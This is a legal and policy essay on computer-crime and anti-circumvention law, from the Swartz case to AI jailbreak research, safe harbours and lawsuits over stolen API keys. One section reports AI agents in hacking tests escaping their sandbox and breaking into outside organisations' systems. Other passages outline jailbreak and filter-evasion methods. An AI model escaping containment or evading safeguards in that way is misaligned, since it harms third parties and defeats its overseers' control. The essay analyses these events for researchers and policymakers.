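| Date in 2010 | Block | How the downloads continued |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | JSTOR refused requests from the laptop's network address | Swartz took a new address the next day |
| 26–27 September | JSTOR blocked more than 250 MIT addresses; MIT cancelled his registration and barred the laptop's hardware address, which identifies its network card | He changed the last character of the hardware address and registered again |
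| 9–12 October | JSTOR cut off all of MIT; MIT barred the altered hardware address | He invented another one, and later plugged the laptop straight into network equipment in a basement closet |
| 26 December | JSTOR blocked a range of addresses in that building | The laptop had a second address outside the range |

The downloads on 9 October caused half the servers in one JSTOR data centre to fail, and engineers feared that the whole service would go down. Swartz then slowed the requests enough to avoid JSTOR's alarms, and between late November and early January he collected more than 4.3 million articles.

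An MIT engineer found the laptop on 4 January 2011, under a cardboard box in the closet. The police left it there and asked MIT to install a camera. Two days later the camera recorded Swartz hiding his face behind a bicycle helmet as he came to collect his equipment. Police arrested him that afternoon after a chase.

Prosecutors argued that Swartz planned to share the articles, citing a 2008 manifesto he had posted that urged people to upload scientific journals to file-sharing networks. Abelson and colleagues considered his purpose an open question. Swartz was not the manifesto's only author, and he had once downloaded law-review articles in bulk to help study who paid for legal research.

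### From four counts to thirteen

Swartz settled with JSTOR in June 2011. He gave up the data, certified that he had kept no copies and paid $26,500, of which $25,000 was for legal costs. JSTOR then told prosecutors that it would prefer no charges.

A federal grand jury indicted him the following month anyway, on one count of wire fraud and three under the CFAA. Massachusetts added six felony charges in November but dropped them in March 2012, because federal prosecutors would not hand over evidence that state law required it to share with the defence.

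The second federal indictment, in September 2012, described largely the same conduct, but prosecutors had split the original charges by date into thirteen counts. Each wire fraud count carried up to 20 years and each CFAA count up to five, so the theoretical maximum sentence rose from 35 years (20 + 3 × 5) to 95 (2 × 20 + 11 × 5).

The prosecutors told MIT's reviewers that their first plea offer was a recommended sentence of three months for a single felony, but Swartz's first lawyer, Andrew Good, remembered an offer of 13 months. After the indictment, Swartz could accept a sentence of up to six months and argue for probation, or accept about four months and give up the chance to argue for it. Every offer required him to plead guilty to a felony.

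Swartz's lawyers asked the court to exclude evidence that MIT and the government had collected, and the judge scheduled a hearing for 25 January 2013. Swartz died by suicide on 11 January, aged 26, and MIT's reviewers wrote that only he knew why.

### Why the maximum sentence misleads

Swartz could have received 35 or 95 years only if a judge had imposed the maximum sentence on every count and made him serve the sentences one after another. In practice, federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which suggest a range based on the defendant's record and the seriousness of the whole episode. According to EFF's *3 Months or 35 Years* (2013), only 1.8% of federal sentences in 2011 were above the suggested range.

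The thirteen-count indictment therefore added 60 years to the maximum but very little to the sentence Swartz could expect. That sentence was still hard to predict. MIT's reviewers estimated about seven years after a conviction at trial. Granick (2013), in *Towards Learning from Losing Aaron Swartz*, calculated 15 to 21 months if the loss was $70,000, and warned that the figure could rise quickly.

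The estimates differ because the guidelines depend heavily on financial loss, and there was no obvious way to value the articles. Granick used a figure of $19 for a single download, which would make 4.8 million articles worth $91 million. In one court filing, prosecutors valued them in the tens of thousands of dollars.

Charge stacking, or splitting one episode into many counts, also helps prosecutors at trial, because the defendant has to defeat every count to avoid a conviction. Granick, a former defence lawyer, adds that jurors tend to assume that someone facing a long list of charges must have done something very wrong. At the time, judges could even lengthen a sentence for conduct of which the jury had acquitted the defendant, a practice the Sentencing Commission largely ended in 2024.

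The gap between the plea offer and the likely sentence after trial puts the most pressure on defendants. Suppose Swartz had faced six months if he pleaded guilty and seven years if he was convicted at trial. If he had cared only about his expected time in prison, pleading guilty would have been the better choice unless his chance of conviction was below about 7% (6 months ÷ 84 months). Even an innocent person with a good lawyer might reasonably put the chance of conviction higher than that.

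But a guilty plea would have guaranteed Swartz a felony conviction, which would have made it harder for him to find work and might have taken away his right to vote. He would have had to swear that he had committed a crime, which Granick says he did not believe. The judge could also have ignored the prosecutors' recommendation and given him a longer sentence.

### Whether prosecutors went too far

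In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, Carmen Ortiz, the US attorney in Boston, said "Stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar". After Swartz's death, she argued in *Statement Of United States Attorney Carmen M. Ortiz* that her office had behaved reasonably. She said that prosecutors knew he had not acted for money, would have recommended six months in a low-security setting, and had never told his lawyers that they would seek the maximum. Her office had, however, put the 35-year figure in its press release.

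The lead prosecutor, Stephen Heymann, told MIT's lawyer that some time in custody was necessary to deter others. He also complained that a "wild Internet campaign" for Swartz had made the case harder to manage. The only campaign MIT's reviewers could identify was a statement and petition from Demand Progress, an activist group Swartz had co-founded. The campaign was a poor reason to treat Swartz more harshly, because defendants are entitled to seek public support.

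Swartz's family blamed "intimidation and prosecutorial overreach" for his death, in a statement quoted in The Forward's *Prosecutor Defends Case Against Aaron Swartz*. Senator John Cornyn asked the attorney general, Eric Holder, why the government had threatened 35 years in prison and then offered three or four months. Holder replied that the offer was a good use of discretion, according to *Holder: DOJ Used Discretion In Bullying Swartz* (2013), a hostile commentary on the exchange.

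Other critics said Swartz had done little harm. Alex Stamos, an expert witness for the defence, wrote in *The Truth about Aaron Swartz's "Crime"* (2013) that the government had no evidence of harm to JSTOR or MIT beyond what their own "silly overreactions" had caused. His claim is hard to reconcile with the server failures of 9 October.

The law professor Orin Kerr took a position between the two sides. In *The Criminal Charges Against Aaron Swartz*, Kerr (2013) thought that some punishment was appropriate, because Swartz had knowingly evaded the blocks and seemed to want to make the law on access to articles unenforceable. But he argued that it should have been the minimum needed to stop Swartz from trying again, and that six months might have been too much. He called the second indictment a scare tactic with no effect on the likely sentence, and pointed out that federal prosecutors routinely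 use such tactics on defendants without famous friends.

Kerr's account fits the evidence best. Swartz's repeated evasion gave prosecutors a serious case, but neither that nor the harm to JSTOR explains why they needed nine more counts for the same events.

### What counts as authorisation

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding "authorized access". The statute does not define "without authorization". Someone exceeds authorized access if they have permission to use the computer but obtain or alter information in it that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The basic offence carries up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000.

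Prosecutors first accused Swartz of accessing computers without authorisation and of exceeding authorised access, but they dropped the second accusation from the 2012 indictment. They would therefore have had to prove that he had no permission to use the computers at all.

Abelson and colleagues doubted whether this was true of MIT's network. They asked whether MIT would have given Swartz a guest login if he had shown his identification at a library. If so, he was arguably an authorised guest who had behaved badly. They asked five MIT network staff whether he was authorised and got five different answers, ranging from "Probably yes" to "no" for the period after MIT began trying to disconnect him. They found no sign that federal prosecutors had ever asked MIT the same question.

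The prosecutors had reasonable answers. MIT gave guests permission for 14 days a year, and the laptop ran in the closet for much longer. MIT had also cancelled the laptop's registration and barred it twice. The defence could have replied that MIT had never withdrawn Swartz's own permission, because it had blocked a device without knowing who owned it. No court decided between these arguments.

On the separate question of access to JSTOR's computers, Granick argued that anyone on MIT's campus had permission to use JSTOR, and that downloading very fast is not a crime even if the server's owner would prefer slower downloads. This argument is a good answer to a charge based only on JSTOR's terms of use, but it is weaker once JSTOR had blocked the laptop and Swartz had disguised it.

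### How the law narrowed after Swartz

In 2013 Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law, a bill that would have stopped prosecutors from treating a breach of a website's terms as a crime in itself. Congress never passed it. It might not have protected Swartz, because he had also evaded technical blocks. The Digital Media Law Project's *The Impact of "Aaron's Law" on Aaron Swartz's Case* reports that Kerr thought the bill would have made no difference and that a lawyer at EFF seemed to agree.

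In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake job applicants and employers to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited this, and the academics sued because they feared prosecution under the CFAA. A federal trial judge in Washington ruled that breaking the terms of such sites would not violate the part of the CFAA at issue. Many audits of AI systems use the same method, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

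In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access to a computer only when they enter parts of it that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not when they use permitted information for a bad reason. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose, so the Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The majority worried that the government's broader reading of the law would turn millions of people who break workplace computer rules into criminals.

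The majority described the test as whether a gate is up or down. It left open whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier, such as a password. The decision would not clearly have helped Swartz, because by 2012 prosecutors had dropped the charge that he exceeded authorised access, and he had got around several technical barriers.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make such systems safer. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds that the department would no longer prosecute most people who had merely broken a contract about access. The research rule may have changed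 little in practice, since Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes it as the department's longstanding informal position.

The policy binds federal prosecutors but not courts, and a defendant cannot enforce it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy does not affect civil claims. An AI company can therefore still sue a researcher whom the government would not prosecute. States can also bring charges under their own computer-crime laws over the same events, as Massachusetts did against Swartz.

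The policy appears to remain in force. Section *9-48.000* of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors was still online in May 2026, and no repeal is known. The department can change the manual at any time, so researchers should read the current wording before relying on it.

The definition may also exclude some AI research. Testing whether a model will help write malware looks like a search for a security flaw. A study of political bias in a chatbot's answers probably does not, so the researchers would depend on *Van Buren* and on the policy against prosecuting breaches of contract.

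### Four ways to break an AI company's rules

AI companies usually let people use their models through an account or a key, a secret string of characters that identifies a paying customer. No appeal court has applied the CFAA to research on a hosted AI model, so the ranking below is an inference from the cases.

| Risk of prosecution | What the researcher does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Uses somebody else's key without permission | The researcher never had permission |
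| Substantial | Opens a new account after a ban | The company has withdrawn permission, and the researcher knows it |
| Usually low | Collects a model's answers in bulk with a program | The account is authorised, but evading limits or overloading servers adds risk |
| Lowest | Breaks the terms of service from an ordinary account | A broken promise alone is usually a contract dispute |

Using a stolen API key is much like using a stolen password. A researcher with good intentions still lacks permission. The key's owner may also be billed for the use, which could support a fraud charge. Finding the key in a public code repository does not help much, because a customer who carelessly exposes a key has not given strangers permission to use the account. Microsoft's suit over software that bypassed its models' safeguards also involved stolen keys.

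The risk of opening an account after a ban depends on how clearly the company withdrew permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. But it ruled against Power Ventures, which kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it in a letter to stop and blocked its network addresses. The Justice Department's 2022 policy also treats people's access as unauthorised once they have received and understood a written notice that unambiguously withdraws permission.

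A researcher is in a better legal position if an automated filter closed their account without explanation than if the company's lawyers told them to stay away. In either case, the researcher could argue that the company lets anyone open an account. That argument would be weaker if they had used a false name and a borrowed phone number to get around the ban, much as Swartz came back under the name "Gary Host".

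Collecting a model's answers in bulk is called scraping. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn pages probably did not violate the CFAA, because anyone can open those pages without authorisation. That protects someone who copies chatbot conversations that users have posted publicly. Most scraping of models happens through an account, so the account's limits also matter. Spreading a million requests over 200 accounts to avoid a limit looks more like evasion than sending them slowly from one. If the requests slow the service for other customers, the company may also claim damage, as prosecutors did on JSTOR's behalf.

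The ranking is different for civil risk. The company that scraped LinkedIn won on the CFAA at an early stage but later lost on breach of contract. An AI company has a stronger commercial reason to sue someone who uses its model's answers to train a competitor than to sue a student who breaks a rule once to report a flaw.

Written permission from the company, for example under a safe harbour for researchers, can lower the risk of everything in the table except using another customer's key. A researcher without permission can still lower the risk by stopping when told to, keeping requests modest and avoiding other people's data.

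### Test agents that reach real systems

Swartz chose which computers to enter, but an AI agent (a model that can run commands and take other actions by itself) may enter one without anyone having chosen it.

OpenAI had reduced some of its models' safeguards for the July 2026 hacking test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish report in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that the test environment had only one link to the outside, through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they got into Hugging Face's systems and carried out about 17,000 actions there in less than two days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause some days later.

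Anthropic then reviewed records of its own tests and found that its models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected.

The CFAA punishes people and companies for intentional unauthorised access to a computer, and no court has decided how the intent requirement applies when a model makes the decision to access it. As with any crime by a company, prosecutors would ordinarily have to show what employees knew and intended. The model's apparent aim is weak evidence of that, because a model can persistently pursue a target while everyone who launched the test believes the target is a mock-up.

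Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could avoid this difficulty by charging a company with recklessly causing damage. The theory would be that the company took a known risk when it disabled safeguards on a capable model that had a route to the internet. But the offence requires that a person first *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. A company that carelessly let a model escape may have been reckless about the access too, and the offence does not cover reckless access.

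They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from one computer to another and crashed many of them. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even though he had not meant to cause the damage. OpenAI says it meant its models to stay inside the test. *Morris* would be a much closer precedent for a researcher who deliberately released a hacking agent onto the internet and lost control of it.

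Researchers' intent can change during a test. Suppose a university group tells an agent to break into a copy of a bank's website, but a mistyped address sends it to the real one. While the group believes the site is a copy, it is not intentionally accessing the bank's computers without permission. Then a student notices real customers' names in the log. If she stops the agent and the group tells the bank, a prosecutor would have little evidence of intent. If she lets the agent run overnight to see how far it gets, the access after she noticed the names is much easier to call intentional.

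Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the voluntary framework for early access to models, makes federal investigations of such incidents more likely. Section 4 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, the wire fraud statute and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. This expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" later used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

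A president cannot create a crime by executive order, and section 4 of the order applies only to access that is already illegal. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that companies testing agents may now face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order changes which cases prosecutors look for. It contains no exception for research, but it does not withdraw the 2022 policy.

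That policy might not protect a laboratory whose agent escapes. A laboratory that tests its own model may be acting in good faith, but it is not accessing the outside company's computer "solely" to find and fix that company's flaws. It would also have to show that it had designed the test to avoid harm, which would be harder if the test had a live internet connection.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Such a record can show that a laboratory took care, but it can also hurt the laboratory if an engineer wrote that the containment would probably fail and a manager went ahead anyway. A laboratory that finds such a warning in its files should fix the containment before it runs the test.

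Victims can sue under the CFAA, but they too must prove a violation of the Act, which bars suits for negligent software design. They may do better with an ordinary negligence claim. Hugging Face, for instance, could argue that OpenAI should have foreseen that models being tested for hacking ability might attack the one piece of software between them and the internet.

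## Jailbreak research and bans on circumvention tools

A jailbreak researcher with an ordinary account has permission to use the company's computers, so the CFAA may not apply to her. A separate law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), bans bypassing the technical protections on copyrighted works and supplying tools for that purpose. Congress passed it in 1998 with pirated films, music and software in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers the safeguards on an AI model.

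### Section 1201's two bans

The first ban, in section 1201(a)(1), makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The second, in section 1201(a)(2), makes it unlawful to make or distribute tools for doing so. Cracking the encryption on a film violates the first ban, and giving someone the program to do it violates the second. Section 1201(b) has a similar rule for tools that defeat copy protection.

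A tool falls under the second ban if any one of these is true:

- its maker designed it primarily for circumvention;
- it has little commercial use apart from circumvention;
- the distributor knowingly markets it for circumvention.

A copyright owner who sues can ask for $200 to $2,500 per violation without proving any loss. A violation is a crime only if the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine.

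Congress wrote two permanent exceptions for researchers. The exception for encryption research covers researchers only if they obtained their copy of the work lawfully and tried in good faith to get permission. Courts also consider whether the researcher has suitable training, told the copyright owner about the findings and published them in a way that advances knowledge. The exception for security testing requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer. Both exceptions let researchers make the tools they need, but neither clearly allows them to give those tools to the public.

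Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One of them covers good-faith security research on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner has agreed. Researchers used to lose this exemption if they broke any other law. In 2021 the Copyright Office replaced that condition with a reminder that other laws may still apply, according to Rapid7 (2021), a security company that had proposed the new wording.

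The temporary exemptions lift only the first ban, so a researcher may be allowed to break a digital lock but not to share the program that broke it.

### The threat against Edward Felten's paper

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove the watermarks (hidden identifying signals) that it planned to put in music files. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded. Winners of the prize had to keep their methods secret, so the team gave up any claim to it and wrote a paper for a conference in Pittsburgh.

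In April 2001 Matthew Oppenheim, a recording-industry executive writing for the group, warned Felten that publishing could expose the researchers to legal action under the DMCA. He argued that the challenge allowed them to attack the watermarks but not to disclose what they learned. The researchers withdrew the paper on the day they were due to present it.

In June the researchers sued, with EFF's help, asking a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they could publish. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue them, and the researchers presented the paper at another conference in August. The judge dismissed the lawsuit in November because he saw no real dispute left.

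Felten's case therefore left no ruling on whether a scientific paper can count as a circumvention tool. The law covers technology, products and services, so applying it to a paper would be a strained reading, and a court would also have to consider the First Amendment. But one letter delayed the paper by about four months at almost no cost to its sender. An AI company could delay a jailbreak paper in the same way, especially if it wrote to the researcher's university and the conference organisers, who have less reason than the researcher to take a risk for the work.

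### Dmitry Sklyarov's arrest and ElcomSoft's acquittal

Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, worked on a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's ebooks. Buyers could use it to back up a book or have it read aloud, but also to make copies for other people. His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, sold it online for about $99, including to Americans. Adobe complained to the FBI, and agents arrested Sklyarov in Las Vegas in July 2001, after he gave a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON.

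Adobe called for his release a week later, after protests, but prosecutors still charged both him and ElcomSoft. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. The charges were about selling the program, not about the talk that had brought him within reach of the FBI.

ElcomSoft went on trial in San Jose in December 2002. The program did what prosecutors said it did, so the verdict depended on whether the company had broken the law wilfully. Judge Ronald Whyte told the jurors they could convict only if ElcomSoft's representatives had known their conduct was illegal and had intended to break the law. Selling a product that could violate copyright was not enough. ElcomSoft's managers said they had believed the program was legal, and the company had sold it openly and stopped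 soon after Adobe objected. The jury acquitted the company on every count. The foreman said afterwards that jurors thought the program was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break American law.

Prosecutors in the same city would have faced much the same requirement if they had charged Phil Zimmermann over PGP. The requirement helps a first offender in an unfamiliar area of law, but it would not have helped ElcomSoft a second time. It is also no defence to a civil suit. Eric Corley gave away his DVD program and still lost to the film studios under the same section. Because the crime requires a commercial motive, a researcher who gives a tool away is more likely to face a civil suit than a prosecution.

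### Whether an AI safeguard protects a copyrighted work

To use section 1201 against a jailbreak, an AI company would have to show that the safeguard controls access to a copyrighted work and that the jailbreak counts as circumvention.

Software is normally copyrighted, and a hosted AI service includes a lot of software. Copyright in a trained model is less certain, because an automated process sets its weights. The model's answers are even less likely to be copyrighted, because American law gives no copyright to text or images that a machine made without a human author.

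In 2004 the Sixth Circuit ruled for a company whose chips let other makers' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. Lexmark's authentication system controlled whether the printer ran, but it did not control access to the program inside, because anyone who owned a printer could read it. A safety filter similarly controls what a model does, but the comparison is imperfect because users of a hosted model, unlike printer owners, cannot read the software.

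An AI company would prefer the Ninth Circuit's 2010 ruling on the online game World of Warcraft. The court held that software for detecting cheats controlled access to the live experience of the game, and that the seller of a program for evading it had broken the ban on circumvention tools. A company could describe a conversation with its model as a live experience too, but it would have to identify something in the model's answers comparable to the game's sounds and scenery, which people had created and which were copyrighted.

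The Ninth Circuit also held that circumvention can violate the ban without any connection to copyright infringement, while another appeals court requires one. Jailbreaking a model usually infringes nobody's copyright, so its legality may depend on which court's rule applies.

### The Copyright Office's decision of 2024

The fullest official discussion of these questions came from the Copyright Office. It had received a petition for an exemption that would let researchers test generative AI models for bias, and supporters broadened the request to include research on whether the models are trustworthy. The supporters included academics, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws.

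In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. She concluded in the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that section 1201 probably did not apply to the research the exemption's supporters described, so they did not need it. Her discussion covers only hosted models tested without the company's permission, because the supporters gave no example of section 1201 hindering anyone who had downloaded a model.

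| Barrier | What researchers said they might do | Perlmutter's view |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Open a new account with valid details, even after a ban | A login does control access, but a valid login does not circumvent it |
| Limits on the number of requests | Slow down, or connect from different addresses | Probably not an access control, and probably not circumvention |
| Filters and safety training | Word requests so that the model answers | Not an access control, and probably not circumvention |

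She reasoned that a measure such as a filter controls access only if users must supply something, such as a password, to get in. Filters let through an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts. The system also processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, so a jailbreak may defeat the safeguard's purpose without disabling it. She also doubted that further training that weakens a model's refusals would count as circumvention, partly because harmless training sometimes weakens them by accident.

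Her other main reason was that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem. Companies can close accounts and change models regardless of section 1201. She cited a study that included only limited tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. Nothing in the study suggested that fear of the DMCA had limited the tests. She also worried that an exemption might imply that similar research without one was illegal.

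The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with her about accounts and request limits but supported the exemption. It disagreed with her about using a jailbreak to obtain a model's system prompt, which it thought would be circumvention. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that companies often give a model and train it not to reveal.

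Extracting a hidden system prompt is the hardest example for Perlmutter's reasoning. Ordinary prompts give people access to the service but are not supposed to reveal the system prompt, and a long one written by employees could well be copyrighted. A researcher who extracts and publishes a system prompt therefore takes a greater risk under section 1201 than a researcher who gets a model to answer a forbidden question. Publishing the full text might also be ordinary copyright infringement.

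The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The office's Suzy Wilson said the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the rationale "actually good news". HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says the ruling reduced the legal risk but did not give researchers the full protection they had asked for.

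HackerOne's caution is justified. A judge may find Perlmutter's analysis persuasive but does not have to follow it, and Perlmutter repeatedly limited it to the evidence before her. Because the exemption was denied, researchers can use her analysis as a good argument but do not have the defence that an exemption would have given them.

In *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office says it received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions in the current round and intends to recommend renewing all but the one for medical device repair. The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Blaze and Bellovin were among those who asked for its renewal, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

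The office has grouped requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027, with replies by 22 March. Anyone seeking protection for AI research in this or a later round will need better evidence than last time, ideally a named project that somebody abandoned because of section 1201.

### Microsoft's suit over stolen keys

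Microsoft took the section 1201 theory to court two months after the denial. On 19 December 2024, it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia under the CFAA, the DMCA and other laws, according to the news site CyberScoop. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers. Those customers bore the cost. Members supplied software that let people with little technical skill use the keys, and a relay that passed on their requests. Users produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* that members resold access, often with different levels of service and payment, and gave buyers detailed instructions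 for making prohibited images.

The February 2025 amended complaint names four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and makes seven claims. The last column of the table below is an inference about a researcher who tests the same service through her own account.

| Claim | Main basis against Storm-2139 | Against a researcher with her own account |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Entering servers with stolen keys | Weak while the account is open |
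| DMCA, circumvention | Stolen keys and evasion of content filters | Only the filter theory is left, and Perlmutter's reasoning contradicts it |
| DMCA, tools | Supplying the software and relay | Possible if she releases a tool, with the same doubts about filters |
| False designation of origin | Images carrying Microsoft's trademark in hidden data | Unlikely if she does not distribute images |
| Racketeering | A pattern of fraud | No basis without fraud |
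| Trespass on computers | Unauthorised use that burdened the servers | Weak unless her tests disrupt the service |
| Interference with contracts | Draining customers' paid accounts | No basis |

Most of these claims don't depend on anyone having bypassed a filter. Microsoft sued three users, accusing them of unauthorized access, even though, by its own account, they had apparently not made any prohibited content.

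The stolen keys make the CFAA claim strong, but they may weaken one of the DMCA claims. Perlmutter noted that most trial courts do not treat using a valid login as circumvention, even when the user had no right to it. A stolen key is a valid login in that sense. Microsoft's answer is that the group also allegedly altered its requests to imitate legitimate ones. Microsoft asked for damages on at least 2,500 violations under each DMCA claim, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim.

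The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft seized a website the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) identifies the judge as Michael Nachmanoff. Microsoft also prepared to refer members to American and foreign police, and dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

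No court is known to have ruled on the DMCA claims after hearing both sides. Early orders of this kind do not settle whether a legal theory is right, and defendants abroad may never appear to dispute it. The suit shows that a company can quickly shut down a business built on stolen access, but it gives very little indication of how a court would treat someone who pays for her own account, tests the model and reports the results.

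### xAI's suit against a user

A company can sue a customer who breaks its rules without relying on section 1201. In 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. The company alleges that the man, who was already facing criminal charges, broke its terms of service by using Grok to make sexual images of children from ordinary photographs. He had not publicly responded to the complaint when The Next Web described the case in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

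xAI says he opened several accounts under false names and kept changing his requests after Grok refused them. It wants damages and an order permanently barring him from the service. The Next Web understands this to be the first suit by an AI company against a user over what its system produced. Microsoft had already sued people who used its models to make images, but they had come in on stolen keys.

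Under a contract theory, xAI has to prove that the user accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss, but not that its filters protect a copyrighted work. Most AI companies' terms forbid evading safeguards, so in principle the same theory covers a researcher who jailbreaks a model from her own account. But the company is much more likely to close her account than to sue her, because she would have caused little loss and a lawsuit would draw attention to the flaw she reported.

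xAI also had a reason of its own to go to court. People in London and Baltimore were suing over what Grok produces, and it helps xAI to present a determined user as the person responsible. That makes the case a poor guide to how often companies will sue.

### Laws on attack tools outside the United States

Britain and Germany can deal with jailbreak tools without relying on copyright law, because both have general laws against tools for computer crime. Both laws reflect the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which calls for bans on tools made for hacking but exempts people who make them for authorised testing.

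Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply an "article" believing that it is likely to be used for a computer offence. It is also a crime to make or supply one intending that use, or to obtain one for that use. Each offence carries up to two years in prison. An article can be a program or data, so a file of jailbreak prompts could qualify. The offence based on belief worries researchers most, because it applies even if they don't want the crime to happen. Guidance for prosecutors tells them to consider whether the article was developed purely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. The last factor counts against a new research tool with only twenty users, even if its author is honest.

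Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, the ban that the Constitutional Court read narrowly in 2009, also carries up to two years in prison. The offences it lists mainly concern gaining access to specially protected data not meant for the person who obtains it.

In both countries, prosecutors would have to connect a jailbreak tool to one of the listed offences, and it is unclear whether they could. Getting a model to reveal another customer's files might give someone access to protected data, but getting it to write an offensive poem does not. A tool that makes a model write working attack code is easier to connect to an offence, because the code can break into somebody's computer.

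Security researchers in Britain have wanted the law changed for years. In 2020, the CyberUp campaign found that 80% of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. The government now plans to include a defence in its National Security Bill, but a June calculation in the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) found that it would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers. A reform clause was live by September, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Its wording matters as much as how many people it covers, because a defence to unauthorised access would not automatically protect someone accused of supplying a tool under section 3A.

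German reform has been slow too. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password in a company's software, used it to look at a database and revealed that customers' data was open to strangers. That November the justice ministry proposed protecting people who access a system to find and report a flaw, but the governing coalition collapsed within days. Latvia has drafted a safe harbour for security researchers as an amendment to its cyber security law, and the public consultation was due to close on 28 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

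### What a safe harbour can promise

The company that owns a model can give researchers permission to test it, without waiting for legislators. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make a legal promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules for reporting flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for that work. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggested that an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, or that researchers could appeal against suspensions.

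Perlmutter's decision supports the case for the second promise. She quoted the paper's warning that legal protection does not prevent a company from closing accounts. A researcher who is protected from lawsuits still cannot test a hosted model without access to it.

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared standard that gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protections. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it and to relax terms of service that would forbid it. The standard covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

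AI companies also pay for some findings. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated all its biological safeguards in a set test, but applicants had to get its approval and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Programmes like this give a researcher permission and money, but the company controls what she may publish. They can also end suddenly. *Policy Pulse* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had paused external safety testing.

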